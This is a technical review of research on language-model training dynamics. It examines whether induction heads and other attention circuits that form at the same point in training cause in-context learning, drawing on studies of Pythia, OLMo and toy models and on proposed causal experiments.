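Reshuffling the training data and removing part of it test different things. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction between methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. Some methods estimate the average result of reshuffling the data and retraining the model, while others estimate how each example affected one particular model. If a circuit forms on time in ten reshuffled runs, no particular stretch of data is necessary for it, but a repetitive stretch could still have triggered it early in the original run.

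Training on a different corpus tests a suspected property of the data only if the two corpora differ in that property. Olsson and colleagues saw the same transition in small models trained only on books, so a trigger specific to the original mixture is unlikely. But books also repeat names and phrases, so repetition could have led training to produce both changes in both corpora.

A stronger comparison would use corpora that differ greatly in repetition. Using the same tokeniser and passages of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues measured a reliability of 54% in the Pile, Pythia's corpus, and 14% in the web text they used for their own models. Researchers could train one model on each corpus, with the same batch size and context length. If neither the circuit's timing nor the capability's differed between the models, repetition would be unlikely to explain the timing. If both differed, repetition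 could have acted on each separately. The corpora also differ in many other ways, so selecting passages from one corpus is a cleaner way to vary repetition. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change which predictions the loss rewards, as Şahin and colleagues did to suppress copying.

### Text just seen and text not yet seen

If a capability score rises during a suspect stretch of training data, the model may have memorised that text. Comparing how well the model predicts that text with how well it predicts text it has not yet seen can separate memorisation from a more general improvement. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), a study of Pythia, provides a template for this test. It defines memorisation as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict that text.

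The model's predictions improve during training even on text it never sees, so the improvement on a training batch is not all memorisation. Lesci and colleagues subtract the general part with a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorisation = (change on text the model trained on) − (change on held-out text)

Both changes are measured from the checkpoint just before the model trained on the batch. The method assumes that, without training on the batch, predictions of the two kinds of text would have improved by the same average amount, even if one kind is harder to predict. It also assumes that training on the batch had no effect before it happened.

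The team sampled 100 sequences from each block of 1,000 training steps, along with 2,000 held-out sequences. Memorisation just after training on a block was stronger early in the run than late, and it broadly followed the learning rate. Much of it had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, when memorisation was strongest for the most recent blocks. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation.

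Lesci and colleagues found that data order affects what a model remembers, although an earlier study of Pythia had found no such effect. They suspect that the results differ because the studies used different measures and statistical methods. A test could likewise miss an effect of data order on a circuit or capability because it isn't sensitive enough.

Researchers could apply the design to in-context learning by measuring the token-loss difference on a suspect stretch of training data and on text scheduled for later in the run. In an invented example, both differences start at 0.15 nats. After the model trains on the stretch, the difference is 0.37 nats on that text and 0.33 on the later text. The estimated effect of memorisation is (0.37 − 0.15) − (0.33 − 0.15) = 0.04 nats. The other 0.18 nats of the rise also occur on the later text, which the model has not seen.

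The suspect stretch could still have caused that general rise. If training on it taught the model to copy, predictions would improve on both kinds of text, and the subtraction would remove the effect being tested. Comparing two kinds of text in one run can't rule this out, so researchers need a second run without the stretch.

To test whether a particular stretch of training text triggered both changes, two runs can start from the checkpoint just before it. One trains on the original text and the other on the same number of ordinary sequences, so that the learning rate and number of updates still match. If the circuit and capability appear at the original time in both runs, the stretch was not the trigger. If they appear later in the second run, the stretch influenced both, but the circuit may still have produced the capability. Repeating the second run with several different replacement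 texts would help show whether the delay comes from losing the original stretch or from something unusual in its replacement.

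## What else forms in the model at the same time?

A circuit might not have caused a capability even if the two still appear at the same point in training after researchers change the learning-rate schedule and reshuffle the text, because other components usually form during the same period. Researchers can plot only the components they know how to measure, so they can mistake the effect of an unmeasured component for that of a measured one.

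A simple model shows how large the error can be. Let A and B be the scores of two components, each rising from 0 to 1 during training, and suppose that both add to a capability score:

Y = a × A + b × B

A researcher who records only A, and fits a straight line to Y against A across the checkpoints, will get a slope of

a + b × s

where s is the slope of the same kind of line for B against A. If both components form in the same gap between checkpoints, s is 1 and A gets all the credit. With a = 0.05 nats and b = 0.20 nats, A would seem to have produced 0.25 nats, five times its real contribution. Measuring B as well doesn't help if the two scores always move together, because any division of the 0.25 nats then fits the curves equally well.

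Sometimes there is no correct way to divide the rise in a capability between components. If two components work only in combination, so that Y = c × A × B, removing either one lowers Y by the full amount c, and their separate "contributions" add up to twice the rise.

### A crowded window

*When Do Attention Circuits Form* followed several kinds of attention head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture of experts that uses only about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The paper scored each head by dividing the attention it pays to a target position by the attention that position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. A head counted as an induction head if it scored at least 50, and the threshold was 30 for the other kinds of head in the table below.

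The table gives the last checkpoint before each milestone and the first checkpoint after it, in billions of training tokens. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | by 20 |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 52 to 117 | by 20 |
| Attention sinks are 10% of all heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 41 |
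| Attention sinks are 50% of all heads | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |

In Pythia, the first three milestones fall in the same gap between checkpoints, from step 512 to step 3,000. A separate check in the same study found that one head already had an induction ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so the first induction head had formed by then. The study's date for induction, 6 billion tokens, is the next checkpoint in its main set. The sinks could have appeared at any point in the gap.

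OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but only 7% of its heads were attention sinks at 117 billion. If a capability rose in OLMo along with the induction heads, the spread of attention sinks would be a poor explanation for it. Previous-token heads are harder to rule out, because an induction circuit needs only one, and knowing when a model had 30 of them is little help in working out when it got its first. The study had one training run per model, and the models differ in data and architecture, so we can't infer from OLMo what happened inside Pythia's gap.

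A component that forms alongside the circuit can also do part of the circuit's job, even if the score used to identify the circuit misses it. One head in OLMoE attends from each token to that token's earlier occurrence. Its induction ratio never rose above 1, yet removing it from the final model lowered accuracy on an artificial copying test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The intact model's accuracy was only 4 to 5%, so removing the head eliminated most of it, but the low baseline makes the estimate fragile.

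The set of induction heads also changed during training. Of the heads that passed the threshold either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both times. Removing the final model's induction heads therefore tests a partly different set from the one that formed alongside the capability.

### Companions with opposite effects

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) attributed the emergence of two abilities in Pythia to the attention heads that appeared at the same time. One ability was completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other was choosing a later year to finish a sentence about a war that began in 1732.

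At each checkpoint, the team estimated how much every connection between components mattered to the task, and kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored each head in that set on how much it behaved like an induction head, a name-mover head (which copies the correct name), a copy-suppression head (which lowers the score of a repeated word), or a successor head (which continues a sequence, such as from "Thursday" to "Friday").

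All four kinds of head emerged at about 2 to 8 billion tokens, as performance rose. Tigges and colleagues were "reasonably sure" that the heads were responsible for the abilities, because they contributed most to the circuits and appeared with or just before the abilities. The circuit search is good evidence that the heads matter to the tasks. The timing is weak evidence of which heads started the rise, since Pythia has only three public checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

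The order in which other components form can even reverse a component's effect. *Copying Before Suppression* describes an example on the same two-name task. In Pythia-160M, accuracy falls to 31.7% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing. At that point, some heads already copy the repeated name, "John", but the head that lowers John's score in the final model directs less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention.

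The paper measures the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Replacing the model's internal state at the second "John" raised this difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.12 in the final model. Information from that position therefore made the early model favor the correct name less and the final model favor it more.

The copying heads formed as accuracy fell, and the suppressing head strengthened as accuracy recovered. Tigges and colleagues point out that suppression helps in Pythia because other components have already promoted both names, so lowering the repeated one leaves the correct one ahead. Someone who tracked only the suppressing head would miss those components and might give it all the credit for the recovery.

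### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Among the components that form alongside induction heads, research on in-context learning has focused most closely on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

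They scored each head for function vectors in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts that demonstrate one task with ten correct examples.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Put the average output back into the head, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

Heads were scored for induction by their attention on repeated random tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' work. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The top 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B. The two scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

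Yin and Steinhardt used eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models to find when the two kinds of head appeared. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. Someone looking for the component that appeared when few-shot accuracy began to rise would choose the induction heads.

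### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each trained model, replacing each removed head's output with its average across tasks. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads.

The first experiment removed heads strictly in order of score. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it more still, especially in larger models. As more heads were removed, the effects of removing the two types converged, as one would expect if the two lists increasingly contained the same heads.

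To account for this overlap, the researchers skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors when removing induction heads, and any in the top 2% for induction when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a great deal. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing the two kinds had similar effects.

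The result suggests that the earlier damage came mainly from heads that scored highly on both measures. It doesn't show which behaviour of those heads mattered, because both versions of the test leave in place any head in the top 2% on both measures. The comparison is also uneven because function-vector heads are chosen for improving answers to few-shot prompts, which makes them likely to matter on other few-shot tasks, while induction heads are chosen for where they attend on random tokens. A small drop in performance after removing heads can also mean that other heads compensated.

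In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three new models trained on the same data in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model with three billion parameters, the second grew from four layers to 36 by duplicating layers during training, and the third ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, so the balance between the two kinds of head depends on how developers build the model.

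### The token-loss difference gives another answer

Induction heads matter more when the score is the token-loss difference. In Yin and Steinhardt's models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this score more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

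Kapl and colleagues found the same contrast in their three models, and their results help to explain it. They removed 9% of the heads and measured how much the loss rose at each token position. After the early tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while removing induction heads raised it by an amount that kept growing with position. Equal increases at the 50th and 500th tokens cancel out in the token-loss difference, so it misses most of what function-vector heads contribute, even where that contribution is large.

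### What remains of the timing argument

Olsson and colleagues' argument was about the token-loss difference. Later experiments mostly support the conclusion drawn from timing for that measure, but whether it holds for few-shot accuracy is disputed.

On one interpretation, the timing was misleading. In the larger trained models, few-shot accuracy depends mainly on heads that appeared about 15,000 steps after accuracy began to rise. A researcher relying on timing would have credited induction heads, but removing those from these models lowers accuracy only slightly.

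The same dates also allow another reading, that induction heads produced the early gains and became less important later. Function-vector heads had barely begun to develop at step 1,000, so they are unlikely to explain a rise that started then. Removing the induction heads from the finished model can't rule this out, because it tests only how the finished model works. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may have contributed to the initial rise and function-vector heads to the later improvement.

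The histories of individual heads give this second reading some support. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They offer two conjectures:

- Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and the model replaces the simpler mechanism once the better one develops. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.
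- Function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. But removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores still does serious damage, which is hard to explain if they depend on the combination.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports a similar history for concept induction heads, which copy whole units of meaning instead of single tokens. Some of the strongest in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores before they developed into concept heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. A head's change of role doesn't show that the later role depended on the earlier one. Several mechanisms may develop more easily in a head that already attends to earlier examples.

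Something else may also have started the rise at step 1,000. Attention sinks and name-mover heads form around that time, and the readout is changing quickly. The date for function-vector heads is uncertain too. It comes from eight checkpoints and an average over the top 2% of heads, which could hide a weak early contribution from one or two of them.

Ablation with exclusion at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would help decide between the readings without any new training. If removing the induction heads at step 4,000 eliminated most of the few-shot accuracy gained by then, those heads probably produced the early gains. If it reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did, the early gains probably came from another component, unless the remaining heads had compensated.

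### Neighbours in every run

Seeing a circuit and a capability appear together in more models doesn't rule out that something else formed at the same time, even if the models have different data and designs. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital and doing multi-step arithmetic. For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy on each task passed 80%.

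The models acquired capabilities in much the same order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations and references to people, then translation and factual knowledge, with multi-step arithmetic near the end.

If models learn skills in a stable order, skills that appear together in one model will tend to appear together in others. Suppose capitalising words and working out who "she" refers to depend on separate circuits, but ordinary text makes both learnable at about the same stage of training. The capitalisation circuit would then appear alongside the pronoun skill in Pythia, OLMo and most other models without contributing to it.

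When checkpoints are far apart, even more changes appear to coincide with each skill. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart. If the 91 tasks emerged at an even rate, four or five would emerge between one checkpoint and the next. In the first 20 billion tokens of Pythia's training, induction heads form, previous-token heads spread and the first attention sinks appear.

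The order is less stable under another definition of emergence. When the team counted a task as emerging once a model reached half of its own best accuracy on it, the average correlation fell to 0.53. At 80% of the best accuracy, it was 0.50. They suggest that a weak model can pass such a relative threshold without being able to do the task. Part of the higher correlation under the fixed threshold may also come from tasks that models never learned. That threshold ranks all of those tasks last, so two models that fail the same hard tasks get matching ranks for them.

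The order in which skills emerge is also an unreliable guide to which skills depend on others. Some of the study's tasks combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both.

### When companions hide a coincidence

When several circuits form together, they can also hide a real connection between a circuit and a capability. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers on prompts with four labelled items and a fifth item to label. Each item had a different label in each of three tasks, and the fifth item never appeared among the examples, so the model had to work out the task instead of copying the answer.

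With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each:

| Accuracy | What the circuit uses |
|---|---|
| 30 to 40% | Only the item it has to label |
| About 75% | That item and the labels in the prompt, without matching labels to items |
| 100% | Each example as an item joined to its label |

With two heads per layer, the steps in accuracy largely disappeared because one head specialised in the circuit that ignores the examples while the other learned to use the whole prompt. The attention measures still changed abruptly, including at around step 30,000. Accuracy did not jump at that point, so a researcher looking for a jump might wrongly conclude that the circuit had no effect.

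A circuit's effect on accuracy can also be too small to see, depending on the data. Minegishi and colleagues calculated this for the label-based circuit in a simpler version with two tasks, in which every item has its own label. The item in question then has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to an example in the prompt, it can't be the answer, so the other must be. With K items in total, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). In all other cases the model has to guess, so its expected accuracy is

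½ × (1 + 4/(K − 1)).

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 items, 56% for 32 and 52% for 128, compared with 50% for guessing every time. Models restricted to this circuit matched the formula closely for 8, 16 and 32 items. The same circuit can therefore add 29 percentage points or only two, depending on the number of items. In the main experiments with three tasks, models with 128 or more items went directly from the first level of accuracy to the last.

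### Tracking every parameter

Researchers could completely rule out other structures that form alongside a circuit if they knew everything that changed during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, did this in a very small model with two layers of one attention head each, no MLPs in those layers, and a final linear layer. Each prompt lists N items with their labels and then repeats one item, whose label the model must give.

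If each item is a vector of D numbers, the model has 28 × D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of D. The proof uses symmetry. The data have the same distribution after any rotation of the item vectors, so the average gradient must also stay the same under rotation. A square block of weights W has this property only if

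E × W × Eᵀ = W

for every rotation or reflection E, which forces W to be a multiple of the identity matrix. Each such block therefore reduces to a single number. A similar argument for the vectors that mark position leaves at most two numbers per block, and the total is three for the first layer, 12 for the second and four for the output.

The team followed all 19 numbers through training. Only three became large, and together they make up an induction circuit. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the repeated item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, and the last outputs that label. When the team trained the model again with only these three able to change, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner. The other 16 were therefore not needed to form the circuit or solve the task.

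Even here, the loss starts to fall before the circuit develops. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, the output number always grows first, after a time proportional to N, while the two attention numbers take a time proportional to N². Until the attention develops, the output is an average over the prompt, which lowers the loss a little because it includes the correct label.

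Nobody can make such a complete list for a large language model. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that no direction in the data is special. Real training starts from random weights and uses batches of text, and tokens such as "the" and "Dursley" are not interchangeable. Researchers can score Pythia 1B's 128 attention heads and its MLPs only for behaviours they have thought to define. They also could not train only the induction circuit's weights from the start, because the rest of the model would never learn the language.

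The toy task also differs from language in how context length affects timing. In the toy task, a longer prompt delays the circuit because only one pair is useful and every additional pair is a distraction. In the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on natural text, the circuit formed earlier when contexts were longer.

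## Could an earlier component be the cause of both?

Components may form together because they all depend on the same earlier component. An induction head needs information about which token came before each position, and a previous-token head usually writes that information to the residual stream, where any later component can read it. If some of these components use it to predict better from context without induction, the previous-token head is a common cause, because it makes the induction head possible and also raises the capability by other routes. Olsson and colleagues suspected that a general ability of heads to use one another's outputs might develop in this window, and that ability could play the same role.

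Some induction circuits have no previous-token head upstream. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second design, in which an earlier head attends to previous occurrences of the current token and copies their positions. The induction head then attends one position further on. Researchers therefore have to identify what a particular circuit depends on before they can test for a common cause.

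### Three interventions, three patterns

Suppose that a token-loss difference rises from 0.15 to 0.40 nats. Let U, C and M be the strengths of the previous-token head, the induction head and a rival mechanism, each going from 0 to 1 as it forms. In this invented model, the induction head and its rival both need the previous-token head:

Y = 0.15 + c × U × C + m × U × M, where c + m = 0.25

The table gives the final score when researchers keep one component from forming, for three ways of dividing the 0.25 nats.

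| Component blocked | Induction head does everything (c = 0.25) | Both contribute (c = 0.10, m = 0.15) | Rival does everything (m = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Previous-token head | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Induction head | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rival mechanism | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Blocking the previous-token head removes the whole rise in every column, so it can't show which mechanism was responsible. Supplying previous-token information early has the same weakness, because the score would then rise early in every column. Only blocking the induction head or its rival tells the columns apart. (The model assumes that neither mechanism makes up for the loss of the other.)

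Comparing dates across training runs doesn't easily rule out a shared cause. Suppose the date when the previous-token head forms varies between runs with a standard deviation of 300 steps. The induction head and the capability each follow it after independent delays, each with a standard deviation of 100 steps. Their dates then have a correlation of 300²/(300² + 100²) = 0.90, although neither affects the other.

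Based on Reichenbach's condition, researchers can adjust for the date of the previous-token head. In this example, the correlation then falls to zero. If the capability instead followed the induction head, again with a delay that varied by 100 steps, a correlation of 0.71 would remain. But the adjustment requires precise dates. If the error in dating the previous-token head has a standard deviation of 100 steps, a correlation of 0.47 remains even when the induction head has no effect on the capability (assuming normally distributed delays and errors).

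### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues tried to move the induction circuit's formation by changing the architecture. Each attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to, and it attends most where the key matches the query. In a first layer, the key at "Dursley" carries no information about the "Mrs" before it. The team's "smeared key" architecture blends each key with the one before:

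new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Here s = 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is always between 0 and 1, and α is a number that each head learns during training. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

In the "Mrs Dursley … Mrs" example, if s is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of "Mrs", so a head looking for "Mrs" will attend to "Dursley". The blending affects only the keys, so the information the head takes from that position is still about "Dursley", and the head can copy it. If s is 0.5, "Mrs" and "Dursley" each carry half of the "Mrs" key, and the head will tend to split its attention between them. The head still has to learn to match and copy, but it no longer needs an earlier head.

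The team predicted that if induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys would go through the transition, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the original time.

The results matched the first set of predictions. One-layer models, which ordinarily gain little in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than ordinary two-layer models did. In the main text, Olsson and colleagues also report earlier acquisition in "larger models", but the paper's model details list smeared-key models with only one and two layers. Apart from the keys, these models had the same proportions and training as the ordinary small models. They graded this evidence as medium for small models and weak for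 large ones.

### What the intervention changed

The natural reading is that the team changed when the circuit formed, and the timing of the capability changed with it. That would be the kind of evidence the formation claim needs if the architecture affected in-context learning only through induction heads.

The change was not that selective, because it gave every head in every layer direct access to information about the previous token, which is the upstream cause in the invented model. A head could use a blended key for something other than induction, such as distinguishing "good" after "not" from "good" after "very", or recognising the second half of a word that the tokeniser had split. If such a head improved predictions late in the context, it would make the token-loss difference rise early in training, and induction heads would also form early.

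The prediction about several contributors has the same gap. It assumes that the other contributors would keep their original timing, which is reasonable only if they don't depend on previous-token information. Any that do would shift in time along with the induction heads.

### Other uses of previous-token information

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from keys to values, the vectors that carry what a head takes from a position. Each head learns how much of each key and value to take from the current position and how much from the previous one. On artificial sequences, a one-layer model with this change learned induction faster than an ordinary two-layer model.

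The change also helped language models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, after 500 billion training tokens.

| Form of the test | Ordinary attention | Shifted keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, five solved examples | 37.3% | 40.9% |
| Multiple choice, no examples | 33.1% | 37.1% |
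| No examples and no multiple-choice format | 30.4% | 32.2% |

Xu and colleagues take the gains in language modelling as implicit evidence that learning induction heads is important. But the gain is no larger with solved examples than without them, and some of it remains when the model can't compare listed options, so better use of the prompt's examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The differences are also uncertain, because each model was trained only once and the ordinary model's five-example score rose seven points between 420 billion and 500 billion tokens.

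The 2.9-billion-parameter model's learned weights are more revealing. Induction requires the previous token's key with the current token's value. By the end of training, only 17 of the model's 128 sets of keys and values gave more weight to that combination, compared with about 32 expected from the random starting weights. Another 52 sets gave more weight to the previous token for both the key and the value, and 50 gave more weight to the current token for both. This count records only which weight is larger, so it can miss heads that perform induction with a more even blend. Still, training did not push most of the model's heads towards the induction arrangement.

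Shifting keys and values can also affect learning in ways that aren't specific to any one mechanism. At a very high learning rate, all five of Xu and colleagues' ordinary models diverged, while all five modified models kept learning. More stable training could make many abilities appear earlier.

A broader modification, the Canon layer, adds to each position a learned weighted sum of its own vector and those of the three preceding positions. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, placed Canon layers before and inside both the attention and MLP parts of each layer in small models, then trained the models on artificial tasks. These models could follow chains of links two to four times as long as models without Canon layers could, and they stored 10 to 15% more facts about invented people. The models might use induction at every link of a chain. The gain in stored facts is harder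 to explain by induction, because the prompt contains no earlier copy of a fact and the model must recall it from its weights.

A later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that a Canon layer in the first block alone gave only a small fraction of the gain on tasks with several links. If the layers helped mainly by doing the job of an early previous-token head, the first block should have provided much more of that gain. The paper also compared ordinary and Canon models on up to two trillion tokens of real text. At eight billion parameters, the Canon model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU accuracy.

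These results are good evidence that mixing neighbouring tokens helps with more than induction. They are weaker evidence about smeared keys, because Canon layers reach further back and feed the MLPs as well as the attention heads. Allen-Zhu's models for real text also used a different positional encoding from the ordinary models.

Some uses of previous-token information do go through induction heads. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that previous-token heads influence the induction heads in the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", so this task does not show previous-token heads acting independently of induction heads. Easier access to the previous token also does not help with every task. Xu and colleagues' modified models were no better than ordinary ones at learning which token follows a memorised pair, probably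 because an ordinary head can already attend to the previous token.

### What the experiment still supports

The smeared-key experiment is still much better evidence than timing alone, because neither the data order nor the training schedule can explain why the transition moved.

The one-layer result is stronger because a one-layer model has no later heads to use the output of earlier ones. Its in-context learning therefore cannot come from the other multi-layer mechanisms that Olsson and colleagues considered the most compelling alternative. The rise depends on previous-token information in the keys, not on depth. An induction head is the most obvious way to use that information, and the team's ablations in small attention-only models support this interpretation.

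In two-layer models, the experiment makes it unlikely that a large part of the rise comes from something unrelated to previous-token information, since that part should have stayed at the same point in training. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise comes from induction heads and how much from other components that use the same information.

### Supplying the finished part during training

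In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how the parts of an induction circuit depend on one another. They held some of a model's activations at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the model learned, which they call clamping. If researchers clamp the upstream part to its finished state, the remaining learning curve shows how the downstream parts develop when that part is in place from the start.

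Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two labeled handwritten characters and then repeated one of them, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to read them from the context. Accuracy first plateaued at 50%, when the model was guessing between the two labels in the prompt. Then the loss fell abruptly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The learning rate was constant, so a change in learning rate could not have caused the jump.

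Singh and colleagues divided the circuit's work into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

Fixing the first layer's weights would not have isolated the later steps, because two trained networks can store the same previous-token information in different directions of the residual stream. When the team trained a new second layer on top of another network's finished first layer, the second layer learned much faster if the two networks had started from the same random weights.

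The team therefore supplied the result of the first two steps directly. For a prompt of the form "A 0 B 1 A", they gave the second layer "A A 0 B A", in which each middle position holds the token before it in the prompt, and recorded where the layer's heads attended. They then ran the original prompt with those attention patterns, so that the heads would copy the right labels. This makes the task somewhat easier than in a real network, where information about a token and its predecessor shares one vector.

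| Part clamped to its finished state | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five steps | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention pattern | Steps 2 to 5 | Much as before |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Reading, matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
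| Steps 1 and 2, and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| Steps 1 and 2, and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

From this pattern, Singh and colleagues identified three interacting subcircuits, one each for the previous-token, matching and copying steps. Reading from the residual stream is split between matching and copying. Each subcircuit can improve gradually when the other two are in place, and the abrupt change comes from learning all three together.

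They illustrate the interaction with a model in which three quantities multiply. In a version with single numbers, a × b × c has to reach 1, and gradient descent changes a at the rate

(1 − a × b × c) × b × c.

If all three start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001, so they barely change for a long time. If b and c are instead fixed at 1, the rate is 0.99. The numbers still being learned take 98 units of time to reach 0.5 if all three must be learned, 4.1 if one is already at 1, and 0.7 if two are.

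A previous-token head is upstream of the induction head in the network, but it doesn't necessarily develop first in training. If only the induction head uses its output, developing the previous-token head does little to reduce the loss until the induction head starts to match and copy. The two then strengthen each other. If other mechanisms also use previous-token information, the previous-token head can develop sooner.

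Which part is slowest to learn can also depend on the data. Adding more kinds of characters made matching, but not copying, harder to learn, and adding more possible labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the jump in the full model. A previous-token head may therefore be necessary for the jump without determining when it happens.

Clamping a component during training can change how other components learn, whereas repairing it in saved checkpoints cannot. When Singh and colleagues perfected the matching part in each checkpoint of an ordinary run, the copying part still appeared to improve abruptly, but it had learned alongside an unfinished matching part. When they clamped matching from the start of training, copying improved smoothly.

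### Many heads to many heads

The upstream part of the circuit consisted of three previous-token heads in the model's first layer. Singh and colleagues traced their connections by leaving only one head active in each layer. Head 1 supported one strong induction head, head 5 supported two, and head 2 supported three. The strongest pair alone reached 90% accuracy when the team preserved the information that the second layer copies.

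With this wiring, several induction heads can appear together because they take input from the same previous-token head. Removing that head may weaken several of them, or hardly affect any if another previous-token head performs the same function.

The other five first-layer heads helped with copying. Removing them while preserving where the second layer attended cut accuracy to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%, which confirms that those heads mainly affect where the second layer attends. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, perhaps because no head was left to help with copying. An intervention meant to supply the earlier component can thus damage something else the circuit needs.

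Singh and colleagues reproduced their main findings with five sets of starting weights, but their task rewards little besides matching and copying. Their experiments show how an induction circuit depends on its upstream part, but not how much that part contributes to language modelling other than through that circuit.

### Blocking only the downstream circuit

A test in a language model would have to prevent induction while keeping previous-token information available. Blocking only the induction head may not be enough, because the previous-token head could then develop less fully. In the middle column of the invented model, blocking the induction head should leave a score of 0.30 nats. If the previous-token head also reached only half its normal strength, the score would be 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.225 nats, and the induction head would seem to contribute 0.175 nats instead of 0.10.

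Smeared keys offer one way to keep the earlier component fixed, because the architecture supplies information about the previous token whether or not any head learns to. Researchers could train two models with smeared keys from the same starting weights on the same data. In one, a mask would stop every head from attending to a position if the token before it matched the current token. This would prevent exact induction but leave most other uses of the previous token intact. A third run would mask the same number of randomly chosen positions to measure how much harm comes from restricting attention at all.

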